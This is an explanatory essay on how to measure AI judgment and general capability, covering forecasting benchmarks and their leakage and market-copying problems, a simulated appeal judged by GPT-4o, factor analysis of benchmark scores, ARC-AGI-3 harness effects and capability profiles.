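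A third person who kept to the base rate would have scored 0.0025, better than the forecaster who adjusted, but she may still have been right to adjust. If the true chance was 10%, a forecast of 10% would average 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 over many such cases, and a forecast of 5% would average 0.0925. Stating the true probability gives the best average score, but the advantage here is so small that only a very large number of questions would reveal it. For the same reason, it is hard to rank good forecasters of similar skill.

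AI forecasters combine base rates and particulars in much the same way. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked a FutureSearch system whether the rate of colds in America will halve by 2040. After five minutes of research, it put the chance at 7%. Its reasons included 50 years of failed work on vaccines and the fact that even COVID lockdowns only modestly reduced the most common cold viruses.

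Some of this good practice comes from the harness. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, prompts its own bots to write down what will happen if nothing changes, and reminds them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo.

### Why past events are a poor test

The quickest way to test a model's forecasts is to ask about events that have already happened, but the answers can leak to the model in several ways, most obviously through its training text. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, warn that later rounds of training can add information from after a model's published cutoff.

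Searching the web causes a similar problem. A tester can limit a search to pages first published before a certain date, but somebody may have edited those pages since. If a company profile edited in March calls a man its "former" chief executive, a model asked for a forecast as of February can work out that he left.

The choice of questions can also give answers away. One question in a real contest in 2026 was whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on the ship MV Hondius. Nobody would have thought to ask this before the outbreak. If a tester later includes it in a set of questions supposedly written months before the outbreak, it reveals to the model that there will be an outbreak on that ship.

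Even without leaks, developers can fit a system too closely to past questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that start-ups give their bots snapshots of old data and rerun them on the same questions as often as they like. This is a sensible way to improve a bot, but if a developer tries 50 versions and reports the best score, part of that score is luck, and the bot will probably score lower on new questions.

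Questions about future events avoid all of these problems, because nobody knows the answers yet. (For older events, a vintage model offers some of the same protection.) The disadvantage is having to wait for the answers. A question about 2030 can't help anyone choose between the models of 2026, so most of the evidence is about forecasts over a few weeks or months.

### ForecastBench

Karger and colleagues built ForecastBench only from open questions. Every night, a program collects new ones from two kinds of source. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people have already given probabilities. "Dataset" questions come from databases and fixed templates, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. Every two weeks, the program draws a new set of questions for the models to answer.

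For comparison, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) answered 200 of the questions in July 2024. The researchers took the median answer in each group, so the human scores show the accuracy of the group rather than of a typical member.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
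| Public's median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with market forecasts | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without them | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The superforecasters were clearly ahead of the best model, which did about as well as the public. Giving models recent news articles didn't help. Models were especially weak on pairs of events, such as whether the stock market will reach a record high and whether America will enter a recession. When the test included such pairs, the best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.130 overall (lower is better). The superforecasters would have scored 0.076 even if they had treated the events in each pair as unrelated.

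Two years later, in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and filters it. Several models then make forecasts, and another model combines their reasoning into a final answer. Cassi AI's system was also the first to rank above superforecasters on market questions, which often concern one-off events and so are harder to answer by looking up a trend.

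"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The test comparing Cassi's system with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would appear 41% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with equal accuracy or a modest lead for either side.

### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the result. In April 2026, its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led on every kind of question. After the July announcement, its *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all came from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving.

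The comparison between the superforecasters and Cassi's system has a serious weakness because they answered different questions. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have settled, and Cassi's system answered none of them. The leaderboard adjusts for this by comparing each forecaster with the market price on the same questions. If a contract pays a dollar when an event happens, a price of 36 cents means that traders give the event roughly a 36% chance. On their 57 questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market had 0.100 (lower is better), a lead of 0.017. Cassi's lead over the market on its own questions was 0.022. Comparing these leads is fair only if beating the market was about equally hard in 2024 and 2026.

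Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone, when they are more accurate in teams. But Karger and colleagues report that about halfway through the nine-day exercise, participants could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Taking the median of their forecasts also helped the humans. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* called it a bit unfair to compare a single model with a group in this way, since individual errors partly cancel out. Cassi's system gets some of the same benefit from using several models.

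The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The results of that round will be much better evidence than further argument about the old comparison.

### Copying the market

Another objection is that the AI systems may be copying human forecasts. ForecastBench shows every participant the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. According to Good Judgment, forecasts by GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A model can get a respectable score by repeating the price, without weighing any evidence.

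ForecastBench now converts Brier scores to an index on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of more than 400,000 forecasts, Dominus (2026) calculated that a model would score 70.9 on market questions by repeating the price in the prompt.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
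| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The ordinary models would have done better by repeating the market price than by trying to improve on it. Three quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no higher than a system that copied the price would. So for most systems, a good score on market questions mainly reflects the knowledge of the people who set the price.

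Cassi's result is different because the leaderboard measures its lead against the price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the price in the prompt. Copying even that newer price would have produced no lead. The system must have found useful information elsewhere, perhaps in another market, or reasoned better than the traders, or been lucky. Dominus found that no entry clearly beat the market after allowing for the number of entries tested. But other people had already singled out Cassi and the superforecasters, so it is reasonable to test those two separately, and in that test both beat the market. The superforecasters also saw and used the prices, so they had the same help as Cassi.

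Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system only matched the market on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. In September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but the difference in Brier score between forecasts of 100% and 92% is only 0.0064. Good Judgment concludes that an AI "structurally cannot" resist overreacting to news if it relies on market trackers. This claim is too strong, because a developer could withhold the prices or tell the system to question them.

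### Contests on Metaculus

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants had forecast outcomes such as the price of crude oil. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. According to Hindustan Times, forecasting bots of this kind use general language models to read the news and analyse data, with extra software to organise the work.

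Liang's low-cost bot beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them, which suggests that much of its skill came from general models that anyone can use. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary chatbots are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

The newspaper doesn't report whether the bot used market prices or other entrants' predictions, so we can't tell how much of its success came from its own analysis rather than from human forecasts.

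A high place in the Cup also doesn't prove that a forecaster is more accurate than the best people. The scoring rewards being close to the right answer for as long as possible, so a bot that updates its forecasts day and night has an advantage over someone with a job. Rank also depends on how many questions a forecaster answers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such contests, reports that one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 humans in the spring Cup. It also ranked 33rd against only the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so nearly everyone it beat had skipped at least a quarter of them.

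Metaculus runs a stricter comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. It combines each team's forecasts and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
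| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals have won every time, but the last two margins were too small to be statistically significant. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The best human forecasters may therefore still be slightly better than the best bots, although comparisons of individuals depend more on luck.

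On well-defined questions about the next few months, the best AI systems weigh public information about as well as very good human forecasters. That contradicts the claim that models in general can't do this. It is harder to say how much experience still matters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, concedes that models lack the tacit knowledge people acquire from living, but argues that this matters less than he used to think. People often rely on a feel for how things go because proper research would take too long, whereas a bot can do the research. To answer one question, Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic from official Ethiopian documents.

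This works only where records exist. None of the forecasting contests includes questions without such records, such as whether a particular client will renew a contract.

### An appeal in a war crimes case

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a simulated appeal, a task where experience should matter a good deal. Earlier researchers had given the same appeal to 31 US federal judges and a group of law students. It was adapted from a case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025).

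The appeal has four versions. The defendant is either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either agrees with precedent (earlier rulings on the same legal point) or conflicts with it. Comparing versions that differ in only one of these factors shows whether that factor influenced the judge. If a judge upholds 90% of the decisions that agree with precedent and 20% of those that conflict with it, whoever the defendant is, then precedent makes a difference of 70 percentage points and sympathy makes none.

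GPT-4o came close to this pattern, since precedent affected it strongly and sympathy for the defendant did not. The students behaved similarly, but the judges did the opposite and were influenced by sympathy. Tech.co's *Study* reports that GPT followed precedent in over 90% of cases and the students in 85%, and that a sympathetic defendant swayed the judges 65% of the time. The judges' figure measures something different, so the three can't be ranked.

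Few judges took part. If each judge decided one version, as is usual in experiments like this, each version had about eight judges, and a single vote would change a group's result by 12 or 13 percentage points. GPT-4o's consistency doesn't show that other models would agree, because running it a hundred times is more like asking one judge the same question a hundred times than like asking a hundred judges.

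### Is stricter better?

Legal scholars call a judge who strictly follows legal rules a formalist, and one who also responds to fairness or sympathy a realist, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* A Washington Post column excerpted in the school's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* says the result shows the judges' "manifest fallibility", their "superior wisdom", or perhaps both.

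The case for the model is that two people in the same legal position should get the same ruling. If a court overturns the conviction of a likeable defendant and upholds that of an unlikeable one on the same point of law, it has treated them unequally. Defenders of the judges can reply that rules sometimes produce bad results that nobody foresaw, and that experienced judges learn to recognise these cases.

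That reply is reasonable in general, but it doesn't fit this experiment well. An unjust precedent is unjust to sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants alike, so a wise judge who rejected it should have rejected it for both. Sympathy might be a good reason for mercy, but courts can usually show mercy in the sentence without changing the law on guilt. On the evidence of this one case, GPT-4o's decisions are easier to defend than the judges'.

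These results are weak evidence of good judgement, though, because a model could get them by following every precedent it sees. Applying a precedent is a form of analogy, and part of a lawyer's skill is spotting differences that make the earlier case a bad guide. The experiment didn't test for this skill. Researchers could add a version in which the precedent looks relevant but concerns a defendant whom the law treats differently, such as a commander instead of a foot soldier. A model that still applied the precedent would be making the same kind of mistake as the officials who relied on a comparison between the Fort Dix virus and the 1918 flu.

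GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the war crimes result doesn't show how current models would decide. A follow-up paper, quoted in a Hacker News thread, used a different problem to compare rules with standards. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, which leaves more to the judge. The GPT model followed the law equally consistently under both. The judges were more likely to follow it under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. One commenter objected that the case was about jurisdiction, a technical matter, rather than fairness. The follow-up supports the finding that these models are strict, but it doesn't test whether they recognise when strictness is a mistake.

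### Choosing the question and taking responsibility

Forecasting contests and simulated appeals both give a model the question to answer, but in 1979 none of Carter's officials thought to ask when the Soviet brigade had arrived. In 1976 Russell Alexander, a public-health professor on the panel that advised the government, did ask the other members what new information would change their minds about vaccinating everyone at once, but nobody gave him a proper answer. Neustadt and May recommend asking his question before any large decision.

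Even if Ford had known that the chance of a pandemic was exactly 10%, he would still have had to use judgement to choose between vaccinating people immediately and storing the vaccine until the virus appeared somewhere else. That choice depended on how fast clinics could deliver the vaccine and how much harm it might do.

The questions in the contests often have little to do with such decisions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, notes that ForecastBench includes questions on chess players' ratings, and that a Metaculus series for bots includes some on podcast rankings. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the start-up Mantic, claims in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can now formulate their own questions. This may be true, but accuracy scores can't show whether those are the right questions.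 To test this, researchers could ask models and experienced officials to write ten questions each at the start of a real decision, mix the lists together, and have the people involved mark a year later which questions would have helped.

Decisions also depend on what would happen if somebody acted. Astral Codex Ten reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, than on ordinary ones. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a decision maker. Countries that start emergency vaccination may well later have more flu than others, because governments start it when they fear an outbreak. Predicting this correctly would not show that vaccination causes flu.

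Finally, somebody has to answer for a decision based on a forecast. David Sencer, who ran the federal disease-control agency and pushed for the vaccination programme, lost his job in 1977. A bot loses points for a bad forecast, but the official who relied on it has to explain why. Brian Cantwell Smith's definition of judgement requires a bot to care about being right, but it matters more to that official whether the bot's reasons can be checked. Telling the Future similarly argues that a decision maker needs to know why an event is likely and what would make it less so, neither of which a bare probability provides.

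## Measures of generality across many tasks

A system could be good at forecasts and court rulings without being good at much else. To judge whether models are generally competent, we need to know whether those that do well on one kind of test also do well on others.

Psychologists have studied generality in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They measure this tendency with correlations, which are 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. In people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50.

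Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in AI. The published version uses March 2024 scores for 591 models on 12 tests. All 66 correlations between the tests are positive, and they average 0.73.

### How factor analysis works

Four of their tests are enough to show the method.

| | US history | Word problems | Statistics and algebra | Law and philosophy |
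|---|---|---|---|---|
| US history | 1 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Word problems | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Statistics and algebra | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Law and philosophy | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 1 |

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could produce such a table. In the simplest version there is only one, a general ability. Each test has a loading λ, which is its correlation with that ability. If two tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

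r₁₂ = λ₁ × λ₂

The correlations among the first three tests are enough to calculate their loadings. For US history, λ² = (0.67 × 0.78) / 0.80 = 0.65, so λ = 0.81. The same method gives 0.83 for word problems and 0.97 for statistics and algebra. The law and philosophy test correlates at 0.84 with statistics and algebra, so its loading should be 0.84 / 0.97 = 0.87.

We can now check the single-ability explanation against the two correlations we haven't used. A single ability would give a correlation of 0.87 × 0.83 = 0.72 between law and word problems, close to the actual 0.73. But it would give only 0.87 × 0.81 = 0.70 between law and history, where the actual correlation is 0.95. The law and history tests must share something else, probably a reliance on reading and general knowledge.

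Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that the general ability accounts for. In this small example the average is 76%. With all 12 tests, Ilić and Gignac got 65.6%, and they also found a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50%.

### One dominant factor

Other studies have found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. In 77 models, the first sum captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about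 97%.

Ruan and colleagues also made predictions, which are better evidence than a correlation table. They fitted a formula to models weaker than GPT-3.5, then used it to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from its scores on simple tests. The prediction was accurate, and programming ability mattered most. So in 2024, at least, a model's scores on short questions were a fairly good guide to how it would do on longer tasks with tools.

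A more recent study, *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026), took 96 model versions' scores on the same 12 tests from a public leaderboard in July 2026. Four of the tests, including GDPval, imitate professional or agentic work. Zhu hid the scores on one work test at a time and predicted them from the other 11 tests.

| Information used for the prediction | Variation explained in the hidden work test |
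|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 46% |
| Average score on the other 11 tests | 77% |
| Three factors from the other 11 tests | 81% |

Three factors predicted only slightly better than a plain average, and this advantage disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. The 11 tests always included the other three work tests, though, and Zhu notes that hiding all four at once would have been stricter.

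Researchers disagree about how many factors there are beyond the first. *ADELE technical blog* notes that one study found three factors and another found only one, and argues that factor analysis needs a much more complete set of tests than anyone has for AI. This is a reasonable objection to naming the smaller factors, but a weaker objection to the finding that scores go up together, which appears whatever the method.

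### A single scale for many tests

If one factor accounts for most of the variation, a single number should describe a model fairly well. Epoch AI publishes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. Few models have taken all of them, and old tests become useless once every new model gets nearly full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains how to join the tests together using models that have taken more than one of them. In a simple form, the expected score is

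score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability.

Suppose an old model scores 90% on an easy test and 50% on a medium one, while a newer model scores 90% on the medium test and 50% on a hard one. If a is 1 for every test, a score of 90% means that C is 2.2 above D, and a score of 50% means that C equals D. Each test is therefore 2.2 units harder than the last. A third model that takes only the hard test and scores 50% is then 2.2 units above the old model, even though the two have taken no test in common.

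The index's units have no natural meaning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 needn't be the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130. *Frontier Lag* (2026) also quotes Epoch's warning that narrow models may get low scores "despite being very capable within their domain". The index is good for ranking general-purpose models, but a hospital or an archive choosing a model for one job should look at the separate scores.

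### What a common factor could mean

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Newer models tend to score higher on all of them, so release dates could make the scores correlate. Age has the same effect on children's shoe sizes and arithmetic scores, because older children have bigger feet and know more arithmetic.

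Statisticians can remove the part of a correlation that comes from a shared trend. If two tests have a correlation of r with each other, and each has a correlation of d with release date, the correlation that remains is

r′ = (r − d²) / (1 − d²)

With r = 0.8 and d = 0.7, it falls to (0.8 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.61, so the tests still correlate, but less strongly than they first appeared to.

Real scores follow roughly this pattern. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analysed 19 models on five tests and found that removing the trend over time reduced the first component's share of the variation from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, a similar adjustment reduced the first factor's share of the variation common to the tests from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range includes no fall at all. According to Zhu, Ryan Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model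 evaluations* (2026) found that adjusting for model size also reduced the average correlation between tests, from 0.64 to 0.48.

A common factor therefore remains among models of similar age, but it may not be an ability in the usual sense. Developers train their models on much of the same text and all try to improve on the same well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each skill needs separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want a model that can do everything.

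Epoch AI's second component gives some support to the contingent world. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and the extra skill evidently didn't spread to mathematics. Epoch considers this weak evidence because the component was barely distinguishable from noise.

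Krakauer sees stronger signs of specialisation. After subtracting the general component, the average correlation between the five tests was −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as trade-offs between skills. But the subtraction would produce roughly that figure by itself. The five tests contribute almost equally to the component, so each model's five remainders must sum to nearly zero. Five quantities that always sum to zero and have equal variance have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

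Factor analysis also can't detect a weakness that every model shares, because it works on differences between models' scores. If no model could remember anything from one day to the next, all of them would score zero on a test of that ability, and the general factor would be just as strong as it would be without this weakness.

### Learning a new skill

In a 2019 paper, François Chollet avoided some of these problems by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argued that a benchmark score measures skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. If one player reaches a certain standard at chess after 200 games and another needs ten million, they are equally skilled, but on this definition the first is far more intelligent.

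ARC-AGI-3 is the latest test in a series based on this idea. A model plays simple turn-based games that it hasn't seen before, without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public played the games first. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so a model that finishes every level but takes more actions than the baseline each time won't get full marks.

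Models did extremely badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
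| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem in July. After each action, the standard harness discarded the reasoning behind it, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When the harness kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting moves, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human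 tester scored 48%. The company has an interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also support it.

Astra's weights were the same in both columns of the table, so the 36-point gap at maximum effort must come from how much of its earlier thinking the model could still use. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

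Which score is fairer depends on the comparison. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, and a shared harness is clearly better for ranking models. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the lower score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. For a comparison with people, though, the adapter seems closer to equal conditions, because the human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

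With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is good evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat skills from their training. It is much weaker evidence about whether they can use context and history, because ARC-AGI-3 leaves both out by design. The games need only very basic knowledge, and their rules and goals are fixed. For these reasons, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

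### Profiles instead of a single number

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, divides general intelligence into ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that matches a well-educated adult scores 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
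| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The profile shows the kind of shared weakness that factor analysis misses. Neither model could store anything new for the long term, and retrieval didn't improve from one model to the other. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports that both scored 67% for fluent recall but zero for avoiding invented facts. Recall counts for 60% of the retrieval mark, so each model scored about 40% (0.6 × 67%), or four points out of ten.

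Critics accept the profile more readily than the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions should get credit towards general intelligence for being fast. One alternative to the total is the geometric mean, calculated by multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root. A system with 57% on every ability would still score 57%, but GPT-5 would score zero because one of its ten scores is zero.

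That rule is too severe, because a person with profound amnesia would also score zero, however well they could read, reason and talk. The zero for memory is also for a model that can't save notes. Agents with saved notes did benefit from experience in the tests of memory, though Reynolds dismisses long context windows and retrieval as ways to "fake persistence". The totals are from October 2025, so they don't cover Astra or other 2026 models.

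In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues use written guidelines to rate how much of each ability or kind of knowledge a question demands. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains that these ratings put questions from very different benchmarks on the same scales. A model's results on the rated questions are used to build a profile of the level of each demand it can usually handle. A separate program uses the ratings to predict whether the model will succeed on a new question, even one from an unfamiliar benchmark.

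Suppose a question about battle axes in ancient Magadha requires level 5 specialist knowledge and level 1 reasoning, while a question about which of two chronicle fragments came later requires level 2 knowledge and level 4 reasoning. A model with level 3 knowledge and level 5 reasoning should fail the first and pass the second. A model with level 5 knowledge and level 3 reasoning should do the opposite. An index that averaged the two abilities would give both models the same score.

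This is probably the most useful of the approaches for someone deciding whether to trust a model with a particular task. Unlike factors, its ratings don't depend on which other models are in the study. But the raters work from the text of the question, so they can't tell how much knowledge of the office a request like "update the client list as usual" needs.

### Broad but shallow, or jagged

In 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested calling language models "broad, shallow intelligence". They attempt almost any problem and use the right kind of language, but they are unreliable because they often answer by analogy with similar wording they have seen. In Marcus's example, when someone changes the old puzzle about getting people or animals across a river, models may give the solution to the familiar version.

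"Shallow" seems the wrong word for the best models of late 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems. Marcus also quoted Chollet's practical test for AGI, which is met when it is no longer easy to find problems that ordinary people can solve without training but AI can't. ARC-AGI-3 was a collection of such problems in the spring but not by September.

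The complaint about reliability is better supported. As the Polish examination showed, a model can come first overall and still fail the same question in every run.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls this unevenness "jagged intelligence". Her essay in The Yale Review describes an experiment by researchers at Apple. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, which makes 190. The researchers added the irrelevant detail that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Models did much worse on problems with such additions. Those were older models, and Astra would presumably solve this problem. The method is still useful, for the same reason as the paired car-wash questions.

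Jaggedness is compatible with a strong general factor. Even with a correlation of 0.73 between tests, knowing a model's score on one reduces the typical error in guessing its score on another by only about a third, since √(1 − 0.73²) = 0.68. That leaves a lot of room for surprises between tests, and still more within a single test. The factor also shows only that models tend to rank in the same order across tests, not that the same things are hard for models and people.

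The Yale Review also describes a network that was right for the wrong reason. It learned to identify cancerous skin lesions partly from the rulers that doctors had placed beside them in photographs. Psychologists who study babies and animals spend years learning to design control experiments that catch this kind of problem, and Mitchell thinks AI researchers should do the same.

### What a convincing test would need

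A test of whether a system can use context and history needs material the system hasn't seen, such as unpublished archives. It should use open-ended questions and give marks for reaching the right conclusion as well as for good prose.

People should take the same test, with the same access to sources. The most useful groups would be experienced people and capable newcomers, because comparing their scores would show how much experience matters for the task.

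Finally, each case should be tested with the right context, the wrong context, and no context. Underwood and colleagues compared right and wrong descriptions of historical writers, but didn't test leaving the description out. Hutchinson's four dimensions for history tests would help choose the questions, but the three versions are needed to show whether the answers depend on the context.

Suppose researchers write 200 cases in which an official needs advice, each with a file of documents that should settle the matter. In the third version, they swap the file for one from a similar case, whose names and dates don't match, so a careful reader can notice the mistake. All the results below are invented.

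| Correct advice | Right file | No file | Wrong file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 74% | 72% |
| Model B | 80% | 40% | 12% |
| Model C | 80% | 40% | 36% |
| Experienced officials | 84% | 44% | 41% |

An ordinary test would include only the first column and rank the three models equal. The other columns allow two subtractions:

benefit of context = score with the right file − score with no file

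harm from wrong context = score with no file − score with the wrong file

Model A gains only 6 points from the right file. Its 80% score may come from broad knowledge or from similar cases in its training data, so it is poor evidence that the model can use a file. Model B gains 40 points, so it uses the file, but it loses 28 when the file is wrong. Model C also gains 40 points but loses only 4, much like the officials.

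With 200 cases in each version, differences of less than about ten points could easily be due to chance, so Model C's loss of 4 points might not be real. Model B's loss of 28 points is much too large to be due to chance.

The middle column needs a second score, because the best response to a missing file is often to request it. Models B and C both score 40%, giving correct advice in 80 of the 200 cases. If B gives confident wrong advice in all of the other 120, while C requests the file in 90 of them, C is a much safer adviser.

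To find out whether the ability is general, researchers could repeat this in fields with little in common, such as diplomatic archives, company invoices and medical notes, and correlate the benefit of context across the fields. They could use models released at about the same time so that general progress doesn't produce the correlation. If the models that gain most from context in diplomatic archives also gain most with invoices, using context is probably a general skill. If the gains are unrelated, a good result in one field would be no reason to trust a model in another.
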